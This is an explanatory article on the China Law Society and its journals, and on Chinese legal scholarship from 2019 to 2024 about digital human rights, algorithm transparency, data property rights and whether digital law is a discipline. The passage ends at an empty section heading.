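# The China Law Society's journals and their scholarship on AI law

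## The China Law Society, its journals and their standing

The China Law Society (中国法学会) is the official national organisation of China's legal scholars and legal professionals. It was founded in July 1982 and is based in Beijing. Its best-known publication is the journal *China Legal Science* (中国法学). It also publishes an English edition of the journal, a magazine for general readers, a newspaper and a yearbook. Since 2019 its journals have carried articles on algorithms, on rights in data and, more recently, on whether China should pass a general AI law. These articles express their authors' views, but the society is so close to the Communist Party and the state that outside readers can easily mistake them for government positions.

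### A people's organisation

The China Law Society's charter, *中国法学会章程* (2019), defines it as a "people's organisation" under the Party's leadership. The term covers bodies, such as the national trade union federation, that are not government departments but through which the Party keeps in touch with a section of society. The charter also calls the society an academic body and part of the "political-legal front", the Party's name for the courts, prosecutors, police and related institutions. A congress amended the charter in January 2025, so the current text may differ in detail from the 2019 version.

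The society is formally self-governing. A national congress of members meets every five years and elects a council, which elects the president. In practice, the Party and state are closely involved in its leadership, funding and local organization. Heads of central Party and government departments hold seats on the standing council because of their posts, and give up those seats when they change posts. The charter lists state appropriations as the first source of income, before membership fees and donations. Provincial and city law societies work under the Party committee at their own level.

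The presidency has long gone to senior figures. Ren Jianxin, president from 1997 to 2003, had headed the Supreme People's Court, and the next president, Han Zhubin, had been the country's chief prosecutor. After the society's congress closed on 11 January 2025, Shenzhen University Law School's *Dean Xiong Wei Elected as Council Member* (2025) reported the election of the current president, Chen Wenqing. Chen is also a member of the Party's Political Bureau and head of its Central Commission for Political and Legal Affairs (Cao and Li, 2025), which oversees the courts, prosecutors and police. Cao and Li's report on the congress for the state newspaper China Daily, *Key role of law societies highlighted*, also describes a letter to the congress in which Xi Jinping told law societies to uphold the Party's overall leadership and to enrich legal research.

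Wang Hongxiang, the executive vice-president and secretary of the society's Party group, handles daily management, according to Zhongnan University of Economics and Law's *Hou Zhenfa and Zhu Fangwei Visited the China Law Society* (2025). Scholars sit on an academic committee that reviews research plans, helps choose prizewinners and advises the leadership. Its chair is Ma Huaide, president of Renmin University and a vice-president of the society, according to Renmin University of China's *Ma Huaide delivers keynote speech at 2025 China Rule of Law Forum* (2026).

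Much of the society's reach into universities comes through its specialist research associations, which cover fields such as constitutional, civil and criminal law. These are separate legal persons with voluntary membership, but the 2019 charter puts their finances, staffing and Party work under the society's supervision. It also requires them to get the society's approval before they change leaders, hold an important academic event or conduct an exchange with foreign bodies. Officials lead some of the associations. Cao and Li mention that Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, also heads the association for intellectual property law.

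### The publications

*China Legal Science* began in 1984 and comes out every two months. It publishes research articles in Chinese, mostly by university academics for other academics, though its readers include people inside the justice system. Peking University Law School (2026) reports that two articles in the journal won prizes for its staff in 2025. Wu Yuhao's article tested how well leniency for defendants who admit guilt works now that prosecutors use it routinely, and won a national award for research on the procuratorate. Cao Zhixun's article proposed a new structure for civil judgments and won a prize for young scholars ten years after it was published.

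The English edition has the same English name as the Chinese journal, *China Legal Science*, which causes confusion in bibliographies. The library catalogue Finna lists the two separately and classes the English edition as peer-reviewed. According to its record, which quotes the foreword to the edition's first issue, one English issue appeared each year from 2001, and the numbering restarted in March 2013 with volume 1, number 1. The edition later became bimonthly. Some of its articles are translations from the Chinese journal. A citation with a volume number usually refers to the English edition, because Chinese scholars cite the Chinese journal by year and issue.

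*Democracy and Legal System* (民主与法制) is a weekly magazine that covers law for the general public. It is older than the society. Cardiff University's index of legal abbreviations, in its entry for *Minzhu yu Fazhi*, gives 1979 as the magazine's first year and *Democracy and Law* as another English title. The similarly named newspaper 民主与法制时报 also belongs to the society but is a separate title. An article in either reaches a wider audience than one in *China Legal Science* but counts for much less in an academic career.

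The *Law Yearbook of China* (中国法律年鉴), first published in 1987, is a reference work. The national legislature's general office, the highest court, the highest prosecuting body and several ministries supply its contents. It is useful for official statistics and texts but does not carry scholarly debate.

### How Chinese law schools rank journals

Chinese universities judge legal scholars largely by where they publish, and they use several overlapping lists to decide which journals count. The broadest is the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI), which tracks citations in a selected set of humanities and social science journals, 583 of them in the 2021–22 list. An evaluation centre at Nanjing University compiles the index, and every page of the university's *中文社会科学引文索引（CSSCI）来源期刊目录（2023-2024）* carries a notice that the list is only for the reference of database users.

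Universities nevertheless use the CSSCI list for other purposes, such as assessing teaching staff. Guangzhou College of Applied Science and Technology's *CSSCI 来源期刊（2021-2022）分级目录* (2022) sorts the CSSCI journals into grades, and a note at the end links the grades to Shandong University of Technology's rules for assessing teaching staff. The general journal 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*) is the only one in the highest grade. The next grade has one journal for each discipline, and the law journal is *China Legal Science*. Its main rival, 法学研究, which the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publishes, is one grade lower, along with six university law journals.

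Not all lists follow that order. Wuhan University Law School's *博士研究生资格论文期刊目录* (2008), which required doctoral students to publish two articles in listed outlets before they could apply for their degree, put 法学研究 first and *China Legal Science* second. The two journals probably share the top of the field, with their order depending on who draws up the list.

Law schools also use a shorter list of core law journals, called CLSCI. The website 中国法学创新网 has published counts based on this list. Its analysis of the 2016 figures, *法理学2016年CLSCI论文数据分析*, is now only of historical interest, but it shows in detail how the counting works. It does not make clear which body chooses the journals. The list then had 16 journals, which published 1,515 articles in 2016. The site sorted these by field and ranked authors and law schools by output. It also separately counted the articles each school had placed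 outside its own journals, which is sensible because so many law journals belong to law schools. East China University of Political Science and Law came first in legal theory with 19 articles, 17 of them in other institutions' journals.

Within the list, the site singled out "three authoritative journals", which published 181 of that year's articles, about 12 percent. The phrase conventionally means *China Legal Science*, 法学研究 and 中国社会科学. Places in them are scarce, so publishing there matters a good deal. The 14 most productive legal theorists of 2016 published only three of their combined 49 articles in these journals.

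The counts behind such rankings are small, so a few articles can change a school's position. The law school of Capital University of Economics and Business, which reposted the analysis to announce its success, had published four CLSCI articles in legal theory in the seven years before 2016. That year it entered the top ten with seven, six of them by its dean, Yu Zhong.

Reviewers at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law still label doctoral students' articles as CLSCI or CSSCI publications according to the journal, as shown in the university's *中南财经政法大学博士研究生代表性学术成果审核汇总表*, a table that reviews the students' work. Articles in the English edition earn credit too. A doctoral student's article there on the use of credit records to deal with minor offences received one of the second prizes in the university's *法学院2025年研究生科研与实践奖励推荐人选汇总表* (2025). This single case is little evidence of how the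 edition compares with Chinese-language journals.

*China Legal Science* does less well on international citations. CNKI's *中国学术期刊国际引证年报（人文社会科学）（2025版）* (2025), from the company behind China's main database of academic journals, ranks Chinese humanities and social science journals by how often international journals cited them in 2024. Neither *China Legal Science* nor its English edition is among the 160 selected titles. This reflects the discipline more than the journal, since no specialist law journal in Chinese was selected, not even 法学研究. China's 344 journals of politics and law received 7,751 international citations, or about 23 each, while economics journals averaged about 127. Legal scholarship is mostly about one country's law and is read mostly in that country. The ranking therefore has almost no bearing on the journal's standing inside China, though it suggests that foreign scholars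 seldom cite Chinese legal research directly. CNKI also cautions against judging an article or a person by the journal.

Another evaluation openly mixes academic and political criteria. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences Evaluation Studies' *中国人文社会科学期刊AMI综合评价报告（2022年）* (2023) graded 76 law journals, rating one "top" and two "authoritative". For social science journals, expert opinion makes up 28 percent of the score and academic influence, measured mainly by citations and reprints, about 32 percent. Influence on policy, judged on evidence from the journals' own editors, makes up another 4.5 percent, and a journal can gain bonus points for serving the central work of the Party and state. Assessors exclude a journal before scoring if they find that it breaches the basic principles of Marxism or the central leadership's current basic policies, or that it has committed serious academic misconduct.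 It is also awkward that the academy running the evaluation publishes 法学研究.

### What official sponsorship implies

The society has full, formal control over its periodicals. Its charter gives it the task of supervising and running its own newspapers, journals and websites. The charter also requires the society to agree with the Party centre on political stance, direction and principle, and to take responsibility for ideology. An author who rejected Party leadership or the constitutional order could not expect to publish in *China Legal Science*.

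But much the same is true of its competitors. All 24 law journals on the Guangzhou list are backed by a public body, whether a university, a state academy, a law society, a prosecutors' institute or a state publishing house, and the Marxism test in the academy's evaluation applies to every journal it grades. Sponsorship by the China Law Society therefore does little to distinguish its journal from other leading Chinese law journals, though these political ties distinguish all of them from journals in countries where editors answer to no political authority.

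The journals allow some disagreement within those limits. The charter repeats the old slogan about letting a hundred schools of thought contend, and the published record partly bears it out. The 2016 analysis describes an article by Yao Jianzong in 法律科学, another CLSCI journal, that attacked a "great leap forward" in the rule of law, meaning boastful official talk with too little patient work behind it. The year before, *China Legal Science* had published an article by Lei Lei that reopened the question of whether the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases" count as a source of law. Scholars in these journals can criticize how the state does something, but it is harder for them to question whether the state should do it at all.

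The political setting probably has more effect on the choice of subject. 中国法学创新网 found that legal theorists in 2016 had concentrated on the rule of law and court reform, both Party priorities at the time, and praised the theorists for responding to the country's needs. A run of articles on one topic may therefore follow an existing official agenda, so their number alone is weak evidence that scholars influenced the government.

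An article in *China Legal Science* has no legal force and does not commit the society. The society speaks in its own name through other channels, such as its annual report on the rule of law, which it released in October 2025 for the seventeenth year running, according to 民商法律网's *Annual Report on the Rule of Law in China (2024) Released* (2025). It also influences legislation mainly outside its journals. Its charter gives it a part in planning, drafting and revising laws. In 2015 it set up a leading group, headed by Zhang Mingqi, one of its vice-presidents, for drafting the Civil Code. Cao and Li report that law societies more recently offered suggestions on the Energy Law and the Private Sector Promotion Law.

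Some people, such as Zhang, take both routes. Zhang published an article on building a law-based society in *China Legal Science* in 2016, while the Civil Code was in preparation. An author's name and other posts are a better guide to an article's weight than the society's name on the cover. For readers trying to predict policy, an article by someone involved in drafting deserves a closer look than one by a scholar with no part in it, even when both appear in the same issue.

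## 2019 to 2022: algorithms and the rights of people subject to them

In 2019 *China Legal Science* published an article in which Ma Changshan, a legal theorist at East China University of Political Science and Law, argued that digital life had produced a fourth generation of human rights. In 2020 it published Su Yu's study of how to regulate algorithms. Both subjects had practical importance because companies and public bodies already used software to set prices, rank people and approve loans. Much of the debate that followed appeared in other law journals, above all in 法学研究, the main rival of *China Legal Science*.

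### Ma Changshan's fourth generation of rights

The idea that human rights come in generations goes back to the French jurist Karel Vasak. The first generation is civil and political rights, which protect the individual from the state. The second is economic, social and cultural rights, and the third is rights that whole peoples claim, such as the right to development. In 2019 the legal theorist Zhang Wenxian proposed "digital human rights" as the core of a fourth generation. Ma took up the claim later that year in 《智慧社会背景下的“第四代人权”及其保障》 ("Fourth-generation human rights" in a smart society and their protection), in the fifth issue of *China Legal Science*.

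Ma Changshan (2018) had already argued in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* that existing law falls short because it dates from the industrial age and assumes physical goods, fixed places and human decisions, while people now live partly in an electronic space that algorithms organise. Platforms write rules for their users, punish breaches and settle disputes, and the largest firms settle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year. Users can only accept the terms or stay away. An account of law that includes only citizens and the state therefore leaves out private companies with powers much like a government's.

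The 2018 article described some harms that Chinese consumers already knew, such as ride-hailing apps that charged more to customers with a record of spending freely. It also described a case in the United States, where programmers from private firms put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system between 2004 and 2007, in effect rewriting the law without authorisation. Thousands of people were treated unfairly as a result.

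Liu Zhiqiang (2021), the chief critic of Ma's 2019 article, gives the fullest account of it in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权*. According to Liu, Ma holds that the natural person has become an "information person", who exists in physical and virtual space at once and whose data are part of who they are. As a result, older rights, such as those to property, social security and education, face threats that their drafters did not foresee, including surveillance, discrimination by algorithm and unequal access to information. The new rights Ma proposes cover control over one's own data, expression through data, fair use of data, privacy and property in data.

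The duties fall on the state and on companies. The state must not leak, damage or misuse the data it collects, and must make platforms respect and protect the people whose data they hold. Southeast University's survey of the debate, *国内外“数字人权的基本理论问题”学术动态* (2021), summarises another text by Ma, from 2020, which calls for special protective institutions and a "moral infrastructure" that respects human rights.

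### Whether these rights are new

Several Chinese scholars had rejected a similar idea well before 2019. According to the Southeast University survey, Huang Xuexian and Chen Feng argued in 2008 that "internet human rights" were simply the basic rights people need when they use computer networks. Zheng Ning wrote in 2016 that online and offline rights look different but are the same in essence.

Liu Zhiqiang, of Guangzhou University's human rights institute, argued this view systematically. Liu first grants that digital rights might be human rights, then asks whether they would form a new generation. Each generation has its typical right-holders, duty-bearers and relations between them. The first generation, civil rights, lets individuals defend themselves against the state. The second, social rights, also lets them claim the state's help and gives companies some duties. The third adds peoples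 and states as right-holders and the international community as a duty-bearer. Liu concludes that digital rights fit the second generation exactly, because they belong to individuals, bind states and companies, and require both restraint and help.

The examples support this, because both involve new threats to old rights. A police database that marks someone as a suspect before any proof of guilt threatens the presumption of innocence, and hiring software that disfavours applicants by race or sex threatens the right to work.

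Liu Zhiqiang's test is too strict. It requires a change in the right-holders, in the duty-bearers and in the relation between them, yet in Liu's own history the right-holder was still the individual when social rights arrived. By that standard, the second generation would not count as a generation either. Liu is probably right that most digital rights extend older ones. Ma's point about the power of platforms still holds, because it does not depend on how one numbers the generations.

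Liu Zhiqiang also doubts that digital rights are human rights. If data can make up a person, a machine with the right data might also qualify as one, and the theory would then undermine the special status of humans that it was meant to protect. This objection works against the idea of an "information person", but a right to see or correct one's credit file doesn't depend on that idea.

The constitutional part of the reply is more practical. China's constitution lists no digital rights, so a new one would have to rest on its general clauses about human rights and personal dignity. Liu Zhiqiang proposes that an unlisted right must both express human dignity and be indispensable to life and development. Liu concedes that control over one's own data passes the first test but argues that it fails the second, because it is less essential than schooling, medical care or work. The Civil Code already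 protects personal information, and people can sue under it. Chinese courts do not decide cases on the constitution alone, so an ordinary statute is likely to help someone harmed by an algorithm more than a constitutional right would. Liu is less convincing in treating education as barely touched by digital technology, since the article appeared in early 2021, after a year in which the pandemic had moved much teaching online.

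The society promoted Ma's work despite the disagreement. In 2023, issue 19 of its magazine *Democracy and Legal System* carried a feature on Ma's prize-winning book 《迈向数字社会的法律》 (Law Towards a Digital Society). Such coverage is a sign of official favour, but hardly evidence that other scholars accepted the argument. Scholars remained divided. The abstract of *数字时代的“数字人权”之辩* (2024) rejects the whole theory of generations, arguing that human rights form one system that can adapt to new technology. The abstract of *数字人权保护的“中国策略”* (2024) assumes that digital human rights exist and presents China's practice as a model for other countries.

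### The dispute over transparency

Enforcing these rights means dealing with software that few people understand. The popular remedy in 2019 was transparency. Shen Weiwei (2019) criticizes this remedy in *算法透明原则的迷思*, published in the journal 环球法律评论. Shen defines transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose an algorithm's source code, input data and results before any harm occurs.

Shen thinks such disclosure is often not feasible because it conflicts with other interests. If airports published the program that picks passengers for extra checks, terrorists could learn to avoid being selected. Google once published its search ranking criteria, but closed the system again after low-quality sites used them to climb the results. Disclosure can also expose personal data and trade secrets. Shen allows exceptions, such as voting machines, which can safely be open because a voter who knows how the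 machine counts still cannot change the count.

Disclosure may achieve little even where it is feasible. Judges and ordinary users cannot read code. Even engineers struggle to predict how the many parts of a large system will interact, and a program that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone studies it. A firm can also hide important facts among many irrelevant ones. Shen cites Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that went unnoticed for about two years in software whose code anyone could inspect. Publishing a rule also does not prove that anyone followed it. Eric Loomis, an American defendant whom a program had rated as likely to reoffend, could still doubt whether the official rule had produced his rating.

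Shen therefore prefers accountability after the fact, through liability, audits, testing and remedies. Shen's model is how American courts dealt with file-sharing software. The courts first looked at whether a service ran through a central server, but later gave less weight to technical design and asked mainly whether the company had contributed to copyright infringement. Shen also argues that regulation after the fact costs less, because consequences are usually easier to establish than the inner workings of a complex program.

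This is a strong case against relying on published code. It is weaker against transparency in a broader sense, because Shen classes explanations and audits as after-the-fact measures. Many defenders of transparency would count these as transparency too. Waiting until harm has occurred is also a problem when the harm is serious or hard to reverse. Shen accepts that prevention makes sense if it costs less than the damage, but doubts that disclosure would prevent much even in cases like air crashes.

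### Sorting the tools

Su Yu's article 《算法规制的谱系》 (The spectrum of algorithm regulation) appeared in issue 3 of *China Legal Science* in 2020. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, cites it when describing a common habit among legal scholars, who treat transparency as a means to an end and begin to doubt it once they find a substitute. An's article responds in part to that habit and to Shen, whom it names.

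An agrees that transparency helps to prove wrongdoing and improve software, and that other tools can sometimes do the same. But An argues that transparency also lets people understand the decisions that shape their lives and adjust to them, which no substitute does. It can also restrain companies where the law cannot easily do so. The press reported that the delivery company Meituan's timing algorithm was putting pressure on its riders and endangering traffic. A legal claim would have been hard to establish, but Meituan disclosed and changed the algorithm to protect its reputation.

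On this basis, An sorts the tools by how strictly the law should impose them. An argues that the law should require tools that directly protect people's freedom and dignity. Tools that mainly serve another purpose should stay voluntary, although a firm that declines to use one should explain why. Where the appropriate disclosure depends on the technology, the law should set the procedure and leave the firm some choice over what it discloses.

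| Tool | What it acts on | Proposed force | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing models that people can interpret | The design of the software | Voluntary | The law should not favour one technology over another |
| Publishing source code | The program itself | Voluntary | Few people can read it; it exposes trade secrets and invites gaming |
| Right to an explanation | A decision about one person | Fixed procedure, flexible content | The firm may withhold technical details if it gives reasons |
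| Filing technical details with a regulator | The model and its settings | Fixed procedure, flexible content | Some settings are random and have no rationale to report |
| Impact assessments and audits | The system's performance and effects | Fixed procedure, flexible content | Suitable measures differ between models; weak without penalties |
| Notice that an algorithm is deciding | What the affected person knows | Strict duty | Existing fines are low |

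An and Shen largely agree on source code but differ mainly over explanations. An points to methods that give a usable reason for a single decision without revealing the whole model. One method changes a single input, such as an applicant's income, and checks whether the outcome changes. An is perhaps too confident, since a simplified account of a complex model can leave out what drove the result. Still, such methods counter the claim that the decisions of a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can see, cannot be explained.

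Chinese regulators were also unsure how much transparency to require. A policy document of September 2021 said that algorithms should be transparent, but the rules on recommendation algorithms issued that December only encouraged it. When An registered on the government's filing system, the fields for the model and its training data were optional. The regulator therefore knew who ran an algorithm and roughly what it did, but not necessarily how it worked.

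*China Legal Science* continued to publish articles on these tools. An cites Li Cheng's 2021 article on discrimination by AI to support the point that transparency helps to detect it. In a 2022 article, Ding Xiaodong argued that the right to an explanation should be mainly procedural, which is close to An's position.

### A refused loan

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions, such as when a bank's software turns down a loan application. Anyone who uses personal information to make such decisions must keep the process transparent and the results fair. If a decision has a major effect on a person's rights or interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse the decision if software alone made it. The article does not define a major effect. Refusing a mortgage would very likely qualify, but refusing a small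 consumer loan might not.

As Shen predicts, publishing the bank's source code would do little for this applicant. Shen says lending is the most typical field in which firms resist disclosure, citing their customers' privacy, patents, copyright, trade secrets and even trademarks. Even if the bank lost that argument, only specialists could read the code, and the model might have changed since the bank refused the application.

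However, accountability after the fact also has a weakness, because an applicant needs some reason to suspect discrimination before complaining of it, and a refusal without explanation provides none. The applicant may not even know that software made the decision. Shen's preferred remedy therefore depends on some openness, starting with notice that software is being used.

An explanation fits the case better. The bank could tell the applicant, for example, that the software would have approved the loan if existing debts had been lower. Using the example of a refused borrower, An likewise argues that without feedback, people cannot learn how the bank sees them or what they could change. In An's view, Article 24 is too general and should set a deadline for the bank's reply and list what the reply must cover. The bank could keep the model's technical details confidential if it gave proper reasons,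 but in principle it could not refuse to explain the applicant's result. A court would settle disputes, much as it does when shareholders ask to inspect a company's accounts.

A truthful explanation of one decision may not reveal a wider bias. An applicant's debts may have decided the matter, while the software also rejects people from one district far more often than their finances justify. No single applicant can see that pattern. Finding and correcting it requires an audit of many decisions and a regulator or court that can act on the findings, and Shen's approach is strongest here. Article 24 by itself gives the applicant a way to begin a challenge but leaves most of this work to other rules.

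### Old questions under a new label

As this debate began, Liu Yanhong's *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019) attacked the wider boom in writing on AI and law. Liu Yanhong, a law professor at Southeast University, accused many authors of attaching the words "artificial intelligence" to whatever they already studied. Some had treated theft from cash machines as an AI problem, though the machines had been in China since 1987 and lawyers had long discussed such thefts without mentioning AI. Others had built theories on the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, which Liu Yanhong regards as an ordinary industrial accident.

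Liu Yanhong argues that some problems were invented. After Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia in 2017, scholars began to ask whether dismantling it would be murder. Liu calls the episode a publicity stunt from which lawyers have nothing to learn. Liu also rejects proposals to punish robots, because deleting a program causes it no suffering and repair shops do it routinely. The underlying complaint is that scholars were offering policy advice instead of doctrine, the work of fitting new cases into a consistent body of law.

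Part of Liu Yanhong's argument is dated because it relied on how little machines could do in 2019. Liu dismissed copyright in AI-generated works partly on the grounds that a program could only assemble words mechanically. The objection to careless labels does not depend on what machines can do.

Liu Yanhong's article names none of the scholars in the dispute over rights and transparency, but its criticism applies to some of their work, most directly to Ma's 2018 article, which calls legal status for intelligent robots an inevitable trend. Ma's fourth generation of rights is open to a milder version of the criticism, that it gives old rights a new name, and Liu Zhiqiang later argued this at length. But Liu Zhiqiang's own worry that "information persons" might one day claim rights against real ones is the kind of speculation that Liu Yanhong mocks.

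This criticism mostly does not apply to the work on regulating algorithms, because credit scoring and price discrimination were already affecting people. Liu Yanhong accepts that algorithmic discrimination had appeared in several fields. Shen even recommends a similar remedy, asking lawyers to rely on familiar ideas such as duty of care, causation and due process instead of becoming amateur engineers.

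## 2023 to 2024: who owns data, and digital law as a field

The concept of property fits data badly. Taking a bicycle deprives its owner of it, but when a company copies a rival's database, the rival still has the data. Data also often comes from dealings between several parties, such as a shopper, a shop and the platform that connects them, and it is often unclear which of them should own it. Chinese scholars spent much of 2023 and 2024 debating whether the law should create property rights in data anyway. They also disagreed about whether the growing body of work on data, algorithms and platforms amounted to a new discipline, digital law (数字法学). *China Legal Science* published articles on both questions.

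### The policy of December 2022

Legislation offered little guidance, since Article 127 of the Civil Code provides only that where other laws protect data and virtual property, those laws apply. Courts mostly relied on unfair competition law instead. When the networking app Maimai took user data from the social media platform Weibo, for example, the court held that Maimai needed permission from its own users, Weibo and Weibo's users. In *数据确权的误区*, Zhou Hanhua (2023) reviews these cases and finds that judges generally avoided deciding who owned the data but still protected the company that controlled it. Zhejiang's courts closed 14 civil cases of this kind between 2016 and mid-2021, and found unfair competition in nine of the ten that went to judgment.

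In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a data policy that Chinese lawyers call the "Twenty Data Measures" (数据二十条). It plays down ownership and instead separates three rights: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to trade in data products. A company might therefore have the right to analyse a set of records but not to sell them. Under the policy, people and firms that help to generate data should also be able to obtain it or have a copy transferred.

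The policy is not a statute, but at least one Shanghai court has since used its terms in a dispute over factory prices. Scholars at first tied each of the policy's three rights to a different stage in the life of data, from raw resource to finished product. In March 2025 the National Data Administration published a glossary that shortened the names to the rights to hold, use and trade data, so that any of the three can apply at any stage.

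### Two schemes for data rights

Sun Jianwei (2024) proposed one answer in 《数字财产权对传统财产权理论的重构》 (How digital property rights reshape traditional property theory), published in issue 5 of *China Legal Science*. Sun starts from Bitcoin, NFTs (unique digital tokens that people buy and sell) and companies' new practice of entering data on their balance sheets. Sun bases the right on control, so that whoever possesses data with the qualities of property may use it without interference. Sun treats Article 127 as the foundation and wants the legislature to build on it with a separate Digital Property Law.

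This works well for Bitcoin, because only the person with the secret key can spend a coin, but less well for ordinary data, because several companies can each control an identical copy. Possession alone does not determine what those companies owe one another or the people the data came from.

Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, deals with shared data more directly in a layered scheme developed over several articles, including one in *China Legal Science* in 2023. Shen's *Data Property Rights*, published elsewhere that year, uses China's land reforms as a model for separating ownership of data from the right to use and profit from it. The fullest version of the scheme is in Shen's *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系* (2025), which divides the parties into sources, whose activity generates data, and processors, who decide how to collect and use it.

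In this version, both the source and the processor have rights in the data itself. The source's rights cover what the source created, such as a review, and the records that the source's activity produced, such as a search history. They extend only to raw data and data that needs only slight processing. Because the processor usually has the only copy, the source also has rights against the processor to obtain the data or have it sent to someone else. The processor's rights are the three in the 2022 policy, and it can grant each of them to others separately.

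The most original part is Shen Weixing's idea of parallel holding. The data's source and its processor can each exclude outsiders from the records they produced together, but neither can exclude the other. Shen takes the model from the Civil Code's rule on jointly developed trade secrets. Under that rule, unless the parties agree otherwise, each may use the secret and license it to others, but needs the other's consent to grant an exclusive licence.

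### A car, its driver and an AI developer

A car might record its speed, position and braking and film the road around it. The carmaker stores the recordings, and an AI developer wants to use them to train driving software.

The carmaker controls the data, so Sun's approach probably favours it. The developer would gain a right of its own once it lawfully held a copy. The driver, who has no copy, would have to rely on other rules, such as those on personal information.

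Under Shen Weixing's scheme the driver is a source, like the smartwatch user in one of Shen's own examples. The driver and the carmaker hold the trip records in parallel. The driver can ask for the records or have the carmaker send them to the developer. The carmaker can license the developer to hold and use the records but not resell them. Shen places the training of AI models under the right to use. As a source, the driver has no right to a share of the profits from the finished software.

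The scheme is less generous in two ways. People who appear in road recordings, such as pedestrians, are not sources in Shen's sense because they did nothing to generate the data. They therefore have no property right in it and must rely on personal information law. The driver also may not pass the data to a direct competitor of the carmaker without a good reason or an agreement. This duty could block the transfer if the developer is building a rival driving system, which is a weakness because a competitor often has the most use for the data.

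A developer might instead collect data that a carmaker has published online. According to Shen, Xu Ke argued in *China Legal Science* in 2021 that such collection helps small firms get data they could not gather alone. Shen would let the developer use the collected data internally but not offer substantially the same commercial service as the carmaker.

### The case against new rights

Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published the main objection in 法学研究. It relies on a distinction drawn in 1972 by two American scholars, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. Under a "property rule", others may take a thing only with the holder's consent and at a price the holder accepts, while under a "liability rule" they may take it without consent and afterwards pay compensation set by someone else. Property rules suit land, which has boundaries that a register can record, but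 Zhou argues that data has no such boundaries. A self-driving car produces between one and five terabytes an hour but still needs data from third parties to cope with different roads and weather, and nobody could bargain over every piece. On this view, any new right in data could have only the weaker protection of a liability rule.

Chinese law already goes further than that. Companies generally need consent to process personal information, and people who break into a company's systems to take data can go to prison. Zhou concludes that a new property right would not protect data any better.

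Zhou also thinks it would do harm. When too many people can each veto the use of something, it goes underused, a problem the American lawyer Michael Heller called the "tragedy of the anticommons". Overlapping patents, for example, can block new products. If driver, carmaker, map supplier and sensor maker all had rights in the same recordings, the AI developer might need permission from each. Zhou points to the European Commission, which in 2017 considered giving the long-term user of a device a property right in the data it generates. Industry was among the opponents, partly because it was so hard to say who the owner would be. The Commission dropped the idea and in 2022 proposed a law that obliges companies holding such data to share it with users.

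The objection is strong against any scheme that gives every contributor a veto. It is weaker against parallel holding, under which the developer could normally take a licence from the carmaker without also needing a property licence from the driver. But to grant an exclusive licence to a fleet's records, a carmaker would seem, on Shen's terms, to need every driver's agreement, unless it had obtained this when it sold the cars. Zhou's two arguments are also in tension, because if the law on personal information already requires the driver's consent, the driver already has a veto, and a property right would at most add to it.

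Xiong Bingwan and He Juan (2023), in *数据确权: 理路、方法与经济意义*, reply that recognising rights in data need not create full ownership. They propose standard forms of right, with the degree of standardisation depending on how well the parties know each other. A developer that buys data from ten unfamiliar carmakers would then know roughly what it was getting without negotiating every term, which should save time and money. But Zhou points out that companies sold packaged data long before this debate, without any special right, which suggests that contracts can achieve much of the same result.

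In the same issue of *China Legal Science* as Sun's article, Du Muzhen (2024) defends data property on constitutional grounds. *财产事实支配的宪法定位及其在数据财产领域的运用* argues that China's constitution recognises actual control over property as a freedom, and that the legislature must therefore create rights to protect it from interference. Du concludes that the case against data property fails. This goes too far, because even if the state has to protect people's control over data, the rules on hacking and unfair competition might already be enough.

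Zheng Jintao (2024) raises a different objection in *数据产品确权的体系批判*, arguing that intellectual property law deliberately leaves some information in the public domain. A carmaker's right in a data product about road conditions might restrict facts that anyone should be free to use.

The two camps are closer on the 2022 policy than their labels suggest. Zhou accepts it, reading its "data property" as quite different from traditional property and mainly a way to let data circulate. Shen's parallel holders, who cannot exclude each other, are not traditional owners either. Peng Chengxin (2026), in *论数字伦理的法律之治*, takes a middle position, accepting the need for rules on data rights but warning against the belief that the law can settle ownership neatly in advance. The legislature has not chosen between these views. Zhang Anyi (2026), in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计*, attributes the lack of legislative progress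 to continuing disagreement among scholars and courts over what kind of right a company has in its data.

### Is digital law a discipline?

An officially recognised discipline in China can have its own degrees, posts and research funds, so whether such questions belong to a new discipline matters more there than it might elsewhere. In 2023 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named digital law as an emerging discipline that law schools should develop faster. Universities have since set up master's and doctoral programmes in it.

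Peng, a civil lawyer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, helped to open the debate with 《数字法学的前提性命题与核心范式》 (The premises and core paradigm of digital law), in the first issue of *China Legal Science* in 2023. Sun Jianwei cites it in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (2026) when arguing that digital law cuts across the older branches of law. For instance, when a company misuses personal information, the victim can sue under civil law, a regulator can impose a fine and, in serious cases, a prosecutor can bring charges. Peng's *领域法学视野下的数字法问题* (2024) describes digital law as "field law", which starts from an area of social life and draws on whichever branches it needs. On this view, digital law adds to civil, administrative and criminal law without replacing them.

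Song Weizhi (2024), in *数字法学真的来了吗?*, rejects digital law as a field. Song argues that it has no clear subject, because its problems are really problems of technology that existing legal theory can handle with some improvement, and that it has produced no theory of its own. Song considers the term a vague label for situations in which people use certain technologies, and "digital society" only one of many ways to look at society.

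Sun replies that critics like Song require a new discipline to be fully developed before they will recognise it. Few branches of law would qualify if each needed its own code and method. Sun also borrows a test from Chen Jinghui's 2023 article on digital law and the division of law into branches. Under this test, a branch exists when the members of the legal world collectively recognise it. Sun counts the new degrees, research teams and associations as such recognition.

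But this evidence mainly shows that digital law exists as an institution, which is compatible with Song's view. Universities can open a degree in response to a policy document whether or not the subject has a theory. On whether digital law has one, the argument over data gives some support to both sides. Zhou analysed the issue with a distinction from 1972 and a comparison with patents, much as Song would expect. Parallel holding is a bigger change, but Shen still drew it from a rule on trade secrets. Sun concedes that the effect on older legal theory is limited and that courts can often solve a digital problem by reading an existing word, such as "property", more broadly.

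In *领域法学的理论反思与证成*, He Songwei (2025) supports research across the branches of law but objects to calling a field independent before it has a settled way of working.

### Counting the boom

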